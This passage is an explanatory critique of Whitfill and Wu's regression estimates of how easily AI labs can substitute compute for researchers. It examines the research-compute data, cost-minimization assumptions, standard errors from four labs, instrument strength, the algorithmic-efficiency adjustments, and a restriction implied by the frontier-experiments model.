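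Research compute is the variable Whitfill and Wu trust least. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was one third of its spending on training compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore assume the same ratio for every lab in every year.

As a result, the first regression does not really contain a separate measure of research compute. Its left-hand side is training compute per employee, apart from a constant. But training compute belongs to the first of the lab's two decisions, the one that the model leaves out. A lab decides how large a model to train partly with customers and competitors in mind, and this may say little about how it trades off researchers against experiments. (In the second regression, training compute then appears on both sides of the equation.)

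The resulting amounts of research compute are also far too small. The commenter who first raised this problem calculated that the method gives OpenAI about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $30 million, whereas OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024. A rough calculation gives a similar cost. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and labs typically get perhaps a third of that in practice. At that speed, 1.3 × 10^25 operations take about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million to $33 million at $2 to $3 an hour.

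Much of the discrepancy comes from two meanings of "training". According to reports based on documents that OpenAI showed investors, the company's 2024 spending was $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute. The commenter suspected that much of the $3 billion went to experiments, since it would pay for about 50 models the size of GPT-4.

Josh You of Epoch AI found in 2025 that this was probably right. He combined the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes them. The $1 billion was part of a larger sum that OpenAI was spreading over several years. He assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion in research and development (R&D) compute. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last months of the year are projections.

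He then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5 he assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges comes to about $400 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or roughly 10 percent of R&D compute. The remaining 90 percent went to experiments and other research work, such as generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released.

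Two Chinese companies have since shown a pattern similar to OpenAI's in 2024, which suggests that OpenAI was not unusual. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. (Cheryl Wu also co-wrote the 2025 paper.) The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages in the 2026 paper.

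| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The 2025 paper assumes the equivalent of 33 cents in the last column. The comparison is not exact, because the table is in dollars and the paper counts FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, since jobs fail, researchers stop to debug and chips sit idle between runs. But experiments would have to be almost 30 times less efficient to bring OpenAI's ratio down to one third, which is hard to believe.

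The differences between the three companies are less certain than the overall pattern. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 percent.

### When a wrong number does no harm

Whitfill replied to the $30 million objection with a short piece of algebra, elaborating on an answer that Wu had given. Suppose that true research compute is qK, where K is the figure in the data and q is the factor by which it is too low. The correct equation is then

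ln(qK/H) = σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ ln(w/r)

Moving q to the other side gives

ln(K/H) = σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) − ln q + σ ln(w/r)

If q is constant, it changes only the constant term, so the slope would be the same whether the data understated research compute by a factor of 30 or 150. With firm fixed effects, q can also differ between labs, so the differences in the table would not matter if they were permanent. It can also vary from year to year without biasing the slope, as long as the variation is unrelated to the relative price of labor and compute.

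The algebra is correct, but the last condition is hard to meet. If q tends to rise or fall as compute gets cheaper, the regression estimates σ − δ instead of σ, where δ is the percentage by which q rises for each one percent rise in the relative price. Suppose the relative price rose tenfold over the decade and q rose from 10 to 100. Then δ is 1, and a true σ of 2 would be estimated as 1. If q had instead fallen from 100 to 10, the same σ would be estimated as 3.

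q might have drifted for several reasons. Labs have changed what they do with their compute as they have grown from research groups into companies with products. They have probably also changed how many models they train without releasing, and how much they disclose about the ones they release. The relative price followed a trend over the same years, so even a slow drift in q would be correlated with the relative price.

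The direction of the bias is unknown because the spending records each cover a single period. They show that q was large for OpenAI in 2024 but not what it was in 2016. As Cunningham and colleagues note, public estimates of R&D compute spending do not yet follow labs over time. Whitfill concluded that the objection should make people more uncertain about the estimates, since "there is clearly a lot going on behind the scenes". In the paper, he and Wu warn that if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and the frontier-experiments estimate badly so.

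Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* describes a new dataset of staff counts and compute spending at leading AI companies, which could replace some of the indirect estimates. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure had grown from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they do not show how much went to research.

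### Whether labs minimize their costs

Even perfect data would give the wrong σ if labs did not choose their inputs as the model assumes. One test of this assumption is to compare how much each input adds to a lab's research with how much the lab spends on it. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research input rises when the lab has one percent more of that input. If one percent more staff raises research input twice as much as one percent more compute, the lab should be spending twice as much on staff as on compute.

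A forum commenter's guesses imply that Anthropic fails this test. The commenter guessed that doubling the number of researchers would multiply Anthropic's output by about 1.5, while doubling its GPUs would multiply it by about 1.18. A given percentage increase in researchers would then be about 2.5 times as valuable as the same percentage increase in compute. But the commenter also guessed that Anthropic spent only 28 cents on wages for each dollar of research compute. If Anthropic were minimizing costs, the two ratios would be equal, but they differ by a factor of 2.5/0.28, or about nine. The commenter thought it more likely that one of the assumptions was wrong than that σ was really as extreme as −0.10 or 2.58.

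Whitfill answered with figures for OpenAI in 2024, when it reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, or 70 cents of salary per dollar of compute. This ratio reduces the gap to about 3.6, but the result depends heavily on what one counts, as the table shows. Every row uses the commenter's guess of 2.5 for the relative value of researchers.

| What counts as spending | Labor cost per dollar of research compute | Gap |
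|---|---|---|
| Commenter's guess for Anthropic | $0.28 | 9 |
| OpenAI: $700 million in salaries, $1 billion in research compute | $0.70 | 3.6 |
| The same, if salaries are 40% of total pay | $1.75 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI: $700 million in salaries, $2 billion in research compute | $0.35 | 7 |
| OpenAI: $700 million in salaries, $4.5 billion in R&D compute outside final runs | $0.16 | 16 |

The gap almost closes under the paper's own assumption about salaries (third row). With Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute went to something other than final runs (last row), the gap is larger than the one the commenter complained about. The 2.5 is also one person's guess about a different company. This test therefore gives little assurance that labs minimize their costs, though it does not show that they fail to.

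A constant gap would not bias σ. A gap of nine would appear if each employee really cost the lab nine times the wage. If τ (tau) is that multiple, the true relative price is τw/r, and the regression equation gains a term, σ ln τ, which is part of the constant if τ does not change. As with q, changes in τ over time can bias σ, and here the commenter had a stronger case, because the AI industry of 2024 is very different from that of the mid-2010s.

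Wages may not capture the full cost of hiring. When a lab doubles or triples its staff in a year, the main cost of another employee may be the time that managers and colleagues spend on training. Economists call this an adjustment cost, and it would have been highest at OpenAI and Anthropic from about 2021, when both were growing fast and compute was cheaper than ever. Labs may also pay something other than the market price for compute. Large buyers may get bulk discounts, and some labs get compute through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic.

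Adjustment costs and compute discounts make the first regression's estimate of σ too high if they have grown over time. Suppose that measured pay rose tenfold relative to the list price of compute and that compute per employee rose a hundredfold, so that σ appears to be 2. If adjustment costs had also doubled the true cost of an employee, and discounts had halved the true price of compute, the true relative price would have risen fortyfold and the correct σ would be about 1.25. A chip shortage would have the opposite effect, because compute would be worth more to a lab than its list price.

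Labs may also have bought compute for reasons unrelated to the current cost of research. The commenter suggested that since ChatGPT's release, labs might be buying it to raise revenue or stockpiling it to use for automated research later. In either case, compute per employee would rise even if labs were not substituting it for researchers.

Whitfill agreed that adjustment costs and bulk discounts would bias the estimate if they changed over time. He suggested adding the previous year's headcount to the regression to address part of the problem, and said that data on Nvidia's discounts for large orders would help. With 27 observations, though, the regression can support few additional variables.

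Cunningham and colleagues argue that even if labs fall short of minimizing their costs, their spending reflects what they believe about the value of each input. An estimate of σ from such data would then show how easily the labs' managers think researchers and compute can replace each other. Those managers know their own research better than outsiders do, but before 2025 none of them had experienced a thousandfold increase in research labor.

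### When headcount stops measuring research labor

The regressions treat employees as the only source of research labor. Whitfill and Wu consider this assumption "very defensible" through 2023 and borderline for 2024, so they also run both regressions without the 2024 data.

Later evidence suggests that the assumption was reasonable for those years but no longer is. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, or running AI that writes code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it was at most 1 percent at the start of the year, and it was probably lower in 2024. But even 1 percent of a very large compute budget can support a lot of AI labor. Over the same six months, the company's internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold. OpenAI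 cautions that these figures measure adoption but do not by themselves show research progress.

Extending the data to 2026 with the same method would give misleading results. Suppose a lab stops hiring and spends the money on compute to run AI researchers. Its headcount stays flat while its research compute rises, so the regression would show a shift from labor to compute, even though the lab has bought more labor. Fixing this would require separating the compute used to run AI researchers from the compute used for experiments, and counting the former as labor.

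The method would then face a deeper problem, because the price of labor would no longer move separately from the price of compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, one AI researcher uses c/A units of compute, where A is algorithmic efficiency, and so costs rc/A, where r is the price of compute. The price of an AI researcher relative to compute is therefore c/A, which does not change when chips get cheaper. Falling chip prices, which provide much of the variation in the 2014–2024 data, could then not be used to estimate σ. Only changes in c or A could, and the method was designed to avoid measuring A.

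Another commenter suggested that much faster or more capable researchers might replace compute even if a larger number of ordinary researchers cannot. The company data provide no evidence on this, because labs could hire more people between 2014 and 2024 but could not hire people who think a hundred times faster. Whitfill agreed that the analysis leaves this out.

Measuring AI labor would require knowing how much each lab spends on inference for its own research. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and found almost no data on this spending.

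## The two estimates and their margins of error

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.583 in the compute specification and at −0.103 in the frontier-experiments specification. Both regressions use the same 27 observations and include a separate constant for each lab.

| | Compute specification | Frontier-experiments specification |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.583 | −0.103 |
| Clustered standard error | 0.341 | 0.176 |
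| Monte Carlo standard error | 0.657 | 0.419 |
| R² | 0.857 | 0.982 |

R² is the share of the variation in research compute per employee that a regression accounts for. The higher R² of the frontier-experiments specification is only weak evidence in its favor, because training compute is on both sides of that regression, which makes a close fit likely.

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone collected the data many times. The two kinds in the table differ because they allow for different sources of error.

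### Clustered errors

A lab with an unusual amount of compute for its staff in one year probably has an unusual amount the next year too, so eleven years of data on DeepMind contain less information than one year of data on each of eleven labs. Ordinary standard errors would be wrong here because they assume that all observations are independent. Clustered standard errors allow any correlation between observations from the same lab and assume only that different labs are independent of each other.

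Clustering is still necessary when each lab has its own constant. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that such constants remove only influences that affect all of a lab's observations equally. If a lab invests heavily in compute for three years and then stops, its constant cannot remove the effect.

Whitfill and Wu cluster their standard errors only by firm, which assumes that the labs are independent of one another. This assumption is also doubtful, since an investment boom or a chip shortage affects all the labs at once. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, data in finance are often correlated both within firms and within years.

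### Monte Carlo errors

Clustered errors don't account for inaccuracies in the data, and many of the figures on pay, compute and chip prices are partly guesses. Whitfill and Wu therefore also calculated Monte Carlo errors. They added random noise to each variable, with more noise where they were less sure of the data, and combined this with a clustered bootstrap, which re-runs the regression on randomly resampled labs. The spread of the results is the Monte Carlo standard error, which is about twice the clustered error in both main regressions.

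The amount of noise reflects the authors' judgment of how good their data are. The version first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gave Monte Carlo errors of 0.68 and 0.30. In the paper, the second error is 40 percent larger, although the estimates and the clustered errors are the same.

Resampling is also crude with so few labs. The usual method draws four labs at random and allows repeats, so one draw in 16 contains neither DeepMind nor OpenAI. The estimate from such a draw uses only data from Anthropic and DeepSeek, which have two or three years each.

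Neither kind of error covers every problem with the data. Independent noise does not capture slow drift, such as a steady change in the ratio of research to training compute. Noise in the relative price also tends to bias the slope in the compute specification toward zero, and a standard error does not measure that bias. If the price data are noisy, the true slope could be steeper than 2.58.

### Why σ cannot be negative

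A negative σ would mean that when researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a lab uses more researchers per unit of compute, which contradicts the assumption that labs minimize their costs.

A σ of −0.103 is also inconsistent with the way the regression equation is derived from the CES formula. It corresponds to a ρ of 10.7, and whenever ρ is above 1, the cheapest way to reach a research target is to buy only one of the two inputs. The regression equation comes from the condition that the ratio of the inputs' marginal products equals the ratio of their prices. When ρ is above 1, the mix that meets this condition is the most expensive way to reach the target.

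However, the regression can produce a negative estimate of σ, and would do so in about half of all samples if the true σ were zero. The estimate of −0.103 is only 0.6 clustered standard errors below zero, or a quarter of a Monte Carlo standard error, so it is reasonable for Whitfill and Wu to treat it as zero.

### Confidence intervals from four labs

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but they can be calculated from the standard errors. A 95 percent interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The Monte Carlo standard errors give intervals of 1.30 to 3.87 for the compute specification and −0.92 to 0.72 for the frontier-experiments specification. The two intervals lie entirely on opposite sides of 1.

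The multiplier of 1.96 assumes a large sample, which for clustered data mainly means many clusters. Here there are only four. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that clustered errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, sometimes much too small. The standard remedy is to use a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. Four labs give three degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 3.18. With the clustered errors, the intervals are then 1.50 to 3.67 and −0.66 to 0.46, compared with 1.91 to 3.25 and −0.45 to 0.24 using 1.96.

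Even 3.18 is probably too small. The theory behind it assumes clusters of equal size and limited dependence among the observations within each cluster. MacKinnon and colleagues find that the method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favorable cases, but with few clusters it often gives margins of error that are much too narrow.

Tiny clusters also add very little information. In an example from the same guide, a sample with five large clusters and 15 tiny ones effectively has five. By that reasoning, this panel is closer to having two clusters than four, because DeepMind and OpenAI supply at least 20 of its 27 observations. With two clusters, the multiplier would be 12.7 and the clustered interval for the compute specification would run from −1.75 to 6.92, which is too wide to rule out much.

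MacKinnon and colleagues prefer a different kind of bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in the sample and randomly flips the signs of its errors. Four labs give only 16 combinations of signs, too few for a reliable test at the 5 percent level, although a variant with six possible weights per lab gives 1,296. They also suggest re-estimating with each cluster left out in turn. Whitfill and Wu do not report this check, which would show how much the results depend on DeepMind or OpenAI.

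The larger multiplier also applies to the Monte Carlo errors, since MacKinnon and colleagues use it for intervals based on bootstrap errors. This combination is the most cautious in the next table, which also shows how much research input a lab would gain from 1,000 times more labor under the CES formula with equal weights. For the frontier-experiments specification, the gains are calculated with the number of near-frontier experiments held fixed and negative values of σ set to zero.

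| Standard error and multiplier | σ, compute specification | Gain in research input | σ, frontier-experiments specification | Gain in research input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 1.96 | 1.30 to 3.87 | 110 to 400 times | −0.92 to 0.72 | 1 to 5 times |
| Clustered, 3.18 | 1.50 to 3.67 | 170 to 390 times | −0.66 to 0.46 | 1 to 1.8 times |
| Monte Carlo, 3.18 | 0.49 to 4.67 | 2 to 420 times | −1.44 to 1.23 | 1 to 90 times |

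At the point estimate of 2.58, a thousandfold increase in labor multiplies research input by about 330. A higher σ would not add much, because the gain would be only about 500 times even if labor and compute were perfect substitutes. The lower ends of the intervals matter more, because at a σ of 0.72 the same increase in labor multiplies research input by about 5, and no amount of labor could multiply it by more than about 6.

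In the first two rows, the low end of the compute specification's interval is far above the high end of the frontier-experiments specification's interval. In the last row, the intervals overlap between 0.49 and 1.23, and both include 1. If the last row is the right one, neither regression alone shows whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements.

### Why the gap is not just noise

The overlap in the last row does not mean that chance could easily explain the difference of 2.69 between the two estimates. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the Monte Carlo errors would imply a standard error of about 0.78 for the difference. The difference would then be 3.4 times its standard error, slightly above even the multiplier of 3.18. Both estimates come from the same observations, so their errors are probably not independent, and the correct standard error could be larger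 or smaller.

The two estimates also come from the same sample, so the difference between them isn't the sampling noise that makes estimates vary from one sample to another. Both regressions have the same left-hand side, and in both σ is the coefficient on the same relative price. They differ only in that one includes training compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the compute specification were correct, including training compute should not change that coefficient.

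More data of the same kind would therefore probably narrow both intervals without bringing them together. Choosing between the estimates requires deciding which equation describes AI research, and the standard errors are no guide to that because each is calculated assuming its equation is correct.

The two estimates cannot both be right. If a lab keeps its training runs the same size, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run is proportional to its research compute. Replacing compute with labor is then the same as replacing experiments with labor, so σ should be the same in both specifications. Averaging the two estimates would give about 1.24, a value that neither specification supports. A forecaster who can't choose between them should put some probability on each.

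### The robustness checks

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions on parts of the data, with a different measure of compute prices, and with local wages as an instrument. The table lists each estimate, followed by its clustered and Monte Carlo errors in parentheses. The intervals use the Monte Carlo errors and a multiplier of 1.96. The exception is the last row, where the paper reports only clustered errors, so the intervals use those and a multiplier of 3.18.

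| Check | Observations | σ, compute specification | 95% interval | σ, frontier-experiments specification | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.583 (0.341, 0.657) | 1.30 to 3.87 | −0.103 (0.176, 0.419) | −0.92 to 0.72 |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.486 (0.672, 0.633) | 0.25 to 2.73 | −0.769 (0.464, 0.567) | −1.88 to 0.34 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.638 (0.449, 0.449) | 1.76 to 3.52 | −0.129 (0.128, 0.418) | −0.95 to 0.69 |
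| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.297 (0.556, 0.810) | 0.71 to 3.88 | −0.007 (0.281, 0.422) | −0.83 to 0.82 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.893 (0.103, 0.123) | 0.65 to 1.13 | −0.127 (0.116, 0.155) | −0.43 to 0.18 |
| Local-wage instrument | 27 | 2.768 (0.309) | 1.78 to 3.75 | 0.126 (0.384) | −1.10 to 1.35 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar in every case they tried, with labor and compute as substitutes in the compute specification and complements in the frontier-experiments specification. That is fair for the frontier-experiments specification, where every estimate is close to zero or negative. It is wrong for one case in the compute specification, where the estimate of 0.893 is below 1 and so makes the two weak complements. Two other estimates in that specification are above 1, but their intervals include 1.

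One of those is the sample from 2020 onward, which is probably the most relevant to forecasts, since the labs of the mid-2010s were much smaller and did different work. The estimate for the compute specification falls to 1.486, and the interval extends from strong complements to strong substitutes. The drop from 2.58 could mean that σ has fallen as the industry has grown, a possibility that Whitfill raised on the forum. But the drop is less than two standard errors, so it could also be chance.

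Leaving out 2024, when AI systems may already have contributed to research, barely changes the results. In this check, the clustered and Monte Carlo errors for the compute specification are both 0.449. In the main regression, the Monte Carlo error is nearly twice the clustered error, so the match may be a copying mistake. With the main regression's error of 0.657, the interval would be 1.35 to 3.93, still above 1.

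The DeepMind sample has the best pay data, nearly all from company accounts. Its estimates are close to the main ones, so the results do not depend on the salaries that Whitfill and Wu pieced together from websites and job postings. But market chip prices suit DeepMind less than any other lab, because it relies largely on Google's own chips. Errors also cannot be clustered by firm when the sample has only one lab, so the smaller of the two errors does not account for correlation between years as the others do.

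Whitfill and Wu also mention a sample that starts after 2022 and a different way of calculating wages, but they give no figures for either. Going by the years the data cover, a sample from 2022 to 2024 would have only about 11 observations for estimating four constants and a slope. Every check reuses some or all of the same observations, so agreement between the checks is weaker evidence than agreement between separate datasets would be.

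### The local-wage instrument

Whitfill and Wu use local wages as an instrument to guard against bias from factors that raise both pay and compute per employee. This changes the estimates to 2.768 and 0.126, each within one Monte Carlo standard error of the main result.

But local wages are an informative instrument only if they predict the relative price. The first-stage F statistic measures how well they do, and researchers have traditionally wanted it to be above 10. It is 124.94 in the compute specification but only 9.88 in the frontier-experiments specification. Once the regression accounts for training compute and lasting differences between labs, local wages no longer predict the relative price very well.

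The threshold of 10 is too low, according to *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020). The paper shows that the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives a true 95 percent interval only if F is above 104.7. Keeping the threshold at 10 requires a multiplier of 3.43, and if F is below 10, the interval must include every possible value.

The compute specification passes the stricter test, so a weak instrument is probably not a problem there. The frontier-experiments specification narrowly fails even the more lenient test. Using the multiplier of 3.43 anyway would give an interval from −1.19 to 1.44, which includes values for both complements and substitutes. The estimate of 0.126 therefore adds little support for the claim that labor and near-frontier experiments are complements.

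The F statistics also come from four labs. The thresholds that Lee and colleagues derive require reliable standard errors, and four clusters may be too few to provide them. MacKinnon and colleagues make no recommendations for instruments with clustered data, because they think neither theory nor simulations yet justify any.

### Adjusting for better algorithms

The estimate of 0.893 almost certainly comes from Davidson's objection that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. Whitfill agreed on the forum that, if this is right, the original estimate for the compute specification is wrong. A lab that buys K units of compute has A × K units of effective compute, so its problem becomes

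minimize wH + rK, subject to F(AK, H) = F̄

A unit of effective compute costs r/A, so the price of effective compute has fallen much faster than chip prices. Whitfill therefore replaced the relative price w/r with Aw/r. No one can observe A inside the labs, so he assumed, based on earlier work by Epoch AI, that it doubled every eight months. His new estimate of σ was 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper describes this check only as an adjustment to how compute prices are calculated, but its figures of 0.893 and 0.103 match his.

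The assumed doubling time of eight months is plausible for recent years. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026, or one doubling about every nine months. Extending the eight-month doubling time back to 2014 is less plausible, since it implies that algorithms became about 33,000 times as efficient in ten years, at the same steady rate in every lab.

If σ were 0.893, a thousandfold increase in labor would multiply research input by about 16 instead of 330, assuming equal weights. Adding labor could multiply research input by at most about 325, and a lab would need far more labor than that to get near this limit.

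However, Whitfill's correction appears to be incomplete. If effective compute is A × K, solving the cost-minimization problem gives

ln(AK/H) = σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ ln(Aw/r)

Here A multiplies both the quantity of compute on the left and the relative price on the right. In the equation Whitfill posted, A appears only in the price. That equation therefore compares the growth of ordinary compute per employee with the falling price of effective compute, which understates how strongly labs responded to the price.

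The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose that everything grew at a steady rate, and let g be the yearly growth of the relative price w/r in natural logarithms. The original estimate of 2.583 then implies that compute per employee grew by 2.583g a year. A doubling every eight months adds 1.04 a year to the logarithm of A. Whitfill's estimate therefore satisfies

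0.893 = 2.583g / (g + 1.04)

This gives a g of about 0.55, so the relative price rose by roughly 73 percent a year and compute per employee roughly quadrupled each year. With A on both sides, the estimate becomes

(2.583g + 1.04) / (g + 1.04) ≈ 1.5

With steady growth, this corrected estimate is a weighted average of 2.583 and 1. Faster algorithmic progress moves it closer to 1, but never below 1. If σ is 1.5, a thousandfold increase in labor would multiply research input by about 170.

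Growth in the real data was not steady, so 1.5 is only approximate, and finding its margin of error would require rerunning the regression. But the estimate suggests that Davidson's objection weakens the evidence for substitutes in the compute specification without reversing it.

In the frontier-experiments specification, the correction should have left the estimate at −0.103, because A cancels out of the number of experiments. The estimate moved to −0.127 in the paper, probably because Whitfill and Wu used the adjusted price in that regression as well.

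## Why controlling for training compute reverses the result

Adding training compute, the only variable that differs between the two regressions, changes the estimate of σ from 2.58 to −0.10. Whitfill and Wu write that they expected the two models to disagree. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while a near-frontier experiment became much more expensive.

### One shift in spending, two prices

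A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum summarized the economics behind both results, and Whitfill agreed with it. Compute got cheaper while wages stayed roughly constant. If labor and compute were complements, labs would have spent a growing share of their research budgets on labor, because cheap compute is of little use without enough people to use it. They didn't, which suggests the two are substitutes.

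The price of a near-frontier experiment rose, because the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If labor and experiments were complements, labs would have spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, so that a shortage of them didn't hold back research. They did, which suggests that the two are complements.

Both arguments rely on the fact that labor's share of research spending fell. A near-frontier experiment costs rT/x and a lab can run xK/T of them, so its total spending on experiments is rK, the same as its spending on research compute. The two specifications therefore use the same spending but different prices.

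For example, suppose pay stays the same, the price of compute falls 90%, training compute rises 1,000-fold and staff grows fivefold. Research compute also rises 1,000-fold, because Whitfill and Wu assume it is always one third of training compute.

| | Compute specification | Frontier-experiments specification |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the second input relative to pay | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
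| Amount of the second input per employee | Rises 200-fold | Falls to a fifth |
| Spending on the second input per dollar of pay | Rises 20-fold | Rises 20-fold |
| Implied σ | 2.3 | 0.35 |

The commenter added that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018 in Whitfill and Wu's data, so the case against an intelligence explosion was weaker than the commenter had expected. This caveat affects both arguments. If compute per employee had stopped rising altogether while compute kept getting cheaper, spending would have shifted toward labor. Labor and compute would then look like complements, and labor and experiments would look like substitutes as long as experiments kept getting more expensive.

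The estimate for the compute specification from 2020 onward is 1.49, so compute per employee was still rising faster than the relative price. The estimate for the whole period is larger, probably in large part because it includes the early years, when the labs were small research groups.

### What remains after subtracting training compute

If research compute is always one third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments, E = xK/T, is x/3 for every lab in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this in a footnote.

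This assumption changes what the second regression measures. The derivation below is not in the paper, but it follows from the published equations and the one-third rule. The regression they ran was

ln(K/H) = a + σ ln(w/r) + b ln T

where a is the lab's constant and b is the coefficient on training compute. Since K = T/3, ln K can be replaced with ln T − ln 3. Subtracting ln T from both sides and reversing the signs gives

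ln H = a′ − σ ln(w/r) + (1 − b) ln T

where a′ is another constant. Research compute has dropped out, and the left side is now just headcount. Running this regression would give exactly the same σ, because subtracting a variable that is already on the right side changes only that variable's own coefficient.

The estimated σ is therefore minus the coefficient on the relative price in a regression of headcount on the relative price and training compute. The published estimate of −0.103 means that, for training runs of a given size, a lab had about 0.1 percent more employees when labor was 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. Given the margin of error, this is indistinguishable from no response.

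If labs could run a fixed number of near-frontier experiments, the lack of a headcount response to the price of compute would be evidence that researchers and compute are complements, because a lab with fixed experiments and a σ of zero has no reason to change its staff when prices change. But a lab's total headcount also depends on how much money it has raised and how many salespeople it needs, so the lack of response is weak evidence about how its researchers use experiments.

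The subtraction also explains why R² is so high, at 0.98. Training compute varied far more than headcount, so most of the variation in compute per employee comes from training compute, which is also on the right side of the regression. If training compute typically differed from its average by a factor of 100 and headcount by a factor of 2, R² would still be about 0.98 even if the regression explained none of the variation in headcount. Whitfill and Wu note that the growth of training compute explains much of the variation, but they don't connect this to the one-third rule.

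The estimate of σ depends strongly on holding the number of experiments constant. In the earlier example, staff grew fivefold and an experiment became 100 times as expensive relative to pay, which gave a σ of 0.35. If the number of experiments had also grown fivefold, σ would be 0, and if it had fallen to a twentieth, σ would be 1. Changes between these two would give values between 0 and 1, even with the same headcount, pay, chip prices and size of training runs.

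Some evidence from after 2024 suggests that the number of experiments a lab can run at the size of its largest model does change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had scaled up training compute by around 100 times with each generation of GPT, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. When training runs shrink and the stock of chips does not, a lab can run more of these experiments.

### An untested restriction

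The frontier-experiments model requires b to equal 1 − σ. In the headcount equation, this means that the coefficient on training compute must equal σ:

ln H = a′ − σ ln(w/(rT))

Headcount should then depend only on the price of labor relative to the price of an experiment. If σ were zero, headcount would not change.

Whitfill and Wu do not report b, so their results table does not show whether the restriction holds. The two published estimates do say something about it. Adding a variable to a least-squares regression changes the other coefficients by an exact amount, which here gives

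2.583 = −0.103 + b × δ

where δ is the percentage by which training compute rose for each 1 percent rise in the relative price. If the restriction held exactly, b would be 1.103 and δ would be about 2.44. But according to the compute specification, training compute per employee rose by 2.58 percent for each 1 percent rise in the relative price. Training compute can only have risen by less than training compute per employee if headcount fell.

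Headcount rose rather than fell, so the published estimates cannot satisfy the restriction exactly. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI data in which total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and they cite the 2025 paper itself for similar growth at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022–2024.

The size of the violation depends on how fast staff grew over the whole period, which the paper shows only in a graph. The next table gives rough values for several growth rates, assuming steady growth and using the earlier estimate that the price of labor relative to compute rose by about 73 percent a year. The last column shows the σ that the regression would give with the restriction imposed.

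| Yearly growth in staff | Implied yearly growth in training compute | Implied b | −0.103 + b (should be 1) | σ with the restriction imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 5.0-fold | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 1.5-fold | 6.2-fold | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 2-fold | 8.3-fold | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 3-fold | 12.4-fold | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year industry-wide since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That rate fits the top row best, though these four labs may have scaled up faster than the industry as a whole.

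Labor and near-frontier experiments are still complements in every row. A thousandfold increase in labor, with the number of experiments fixed, would multiply research input by only 1.2 to 2.4. So for the full sample, imposing the restriction would replace an impossible negative estimate with a possible one but would hardly change the forecast.

The restriction could matter more for recent years. The unrestricted estimates from 2020 onward are 1.486 and −0.769. If staff doubled every year and the relative price rose at the same rate as before, the two coefficients in the frontier-experiments specification would sum to only about 0.05. Imposing the restriction would raise σ from −0.77 to about 0.7, and a thousandfold increase in labor would then multiply research input by about 5.

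Under these assumptions, with research compute a fixed fraction of training compute, a finding of substitutes in the compute specification guarantees a finding of complements in the experiments specification, whatever researchers at the labs actually do. If the compute specification gives a σ above 1, spending has shifted from labor to compute, and therefore also to experiments. Because the number of experiments is fixed while staff grows, experiments per employee must have fallen as their relative price rose, so σ in the experiments specification is above zero. It is below 1 because spending still shifted toward experiments.

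The violation could still be due to chance, given the large standard errors. A proper test needs the standard error of the sum of the two coefficients, which the paper does not give. But Whitfill posted the main data file online, so anyone could run the test.

### Cheaper chips and larger models in the same years

The compute specification avoids this problem with the number of experiments, but it is more exposed to the shared trend toward cheaper compute and larger models. Without a separate constant for each year, the regression attributes to falling prices all the growth in compute per employee that coincided with them.

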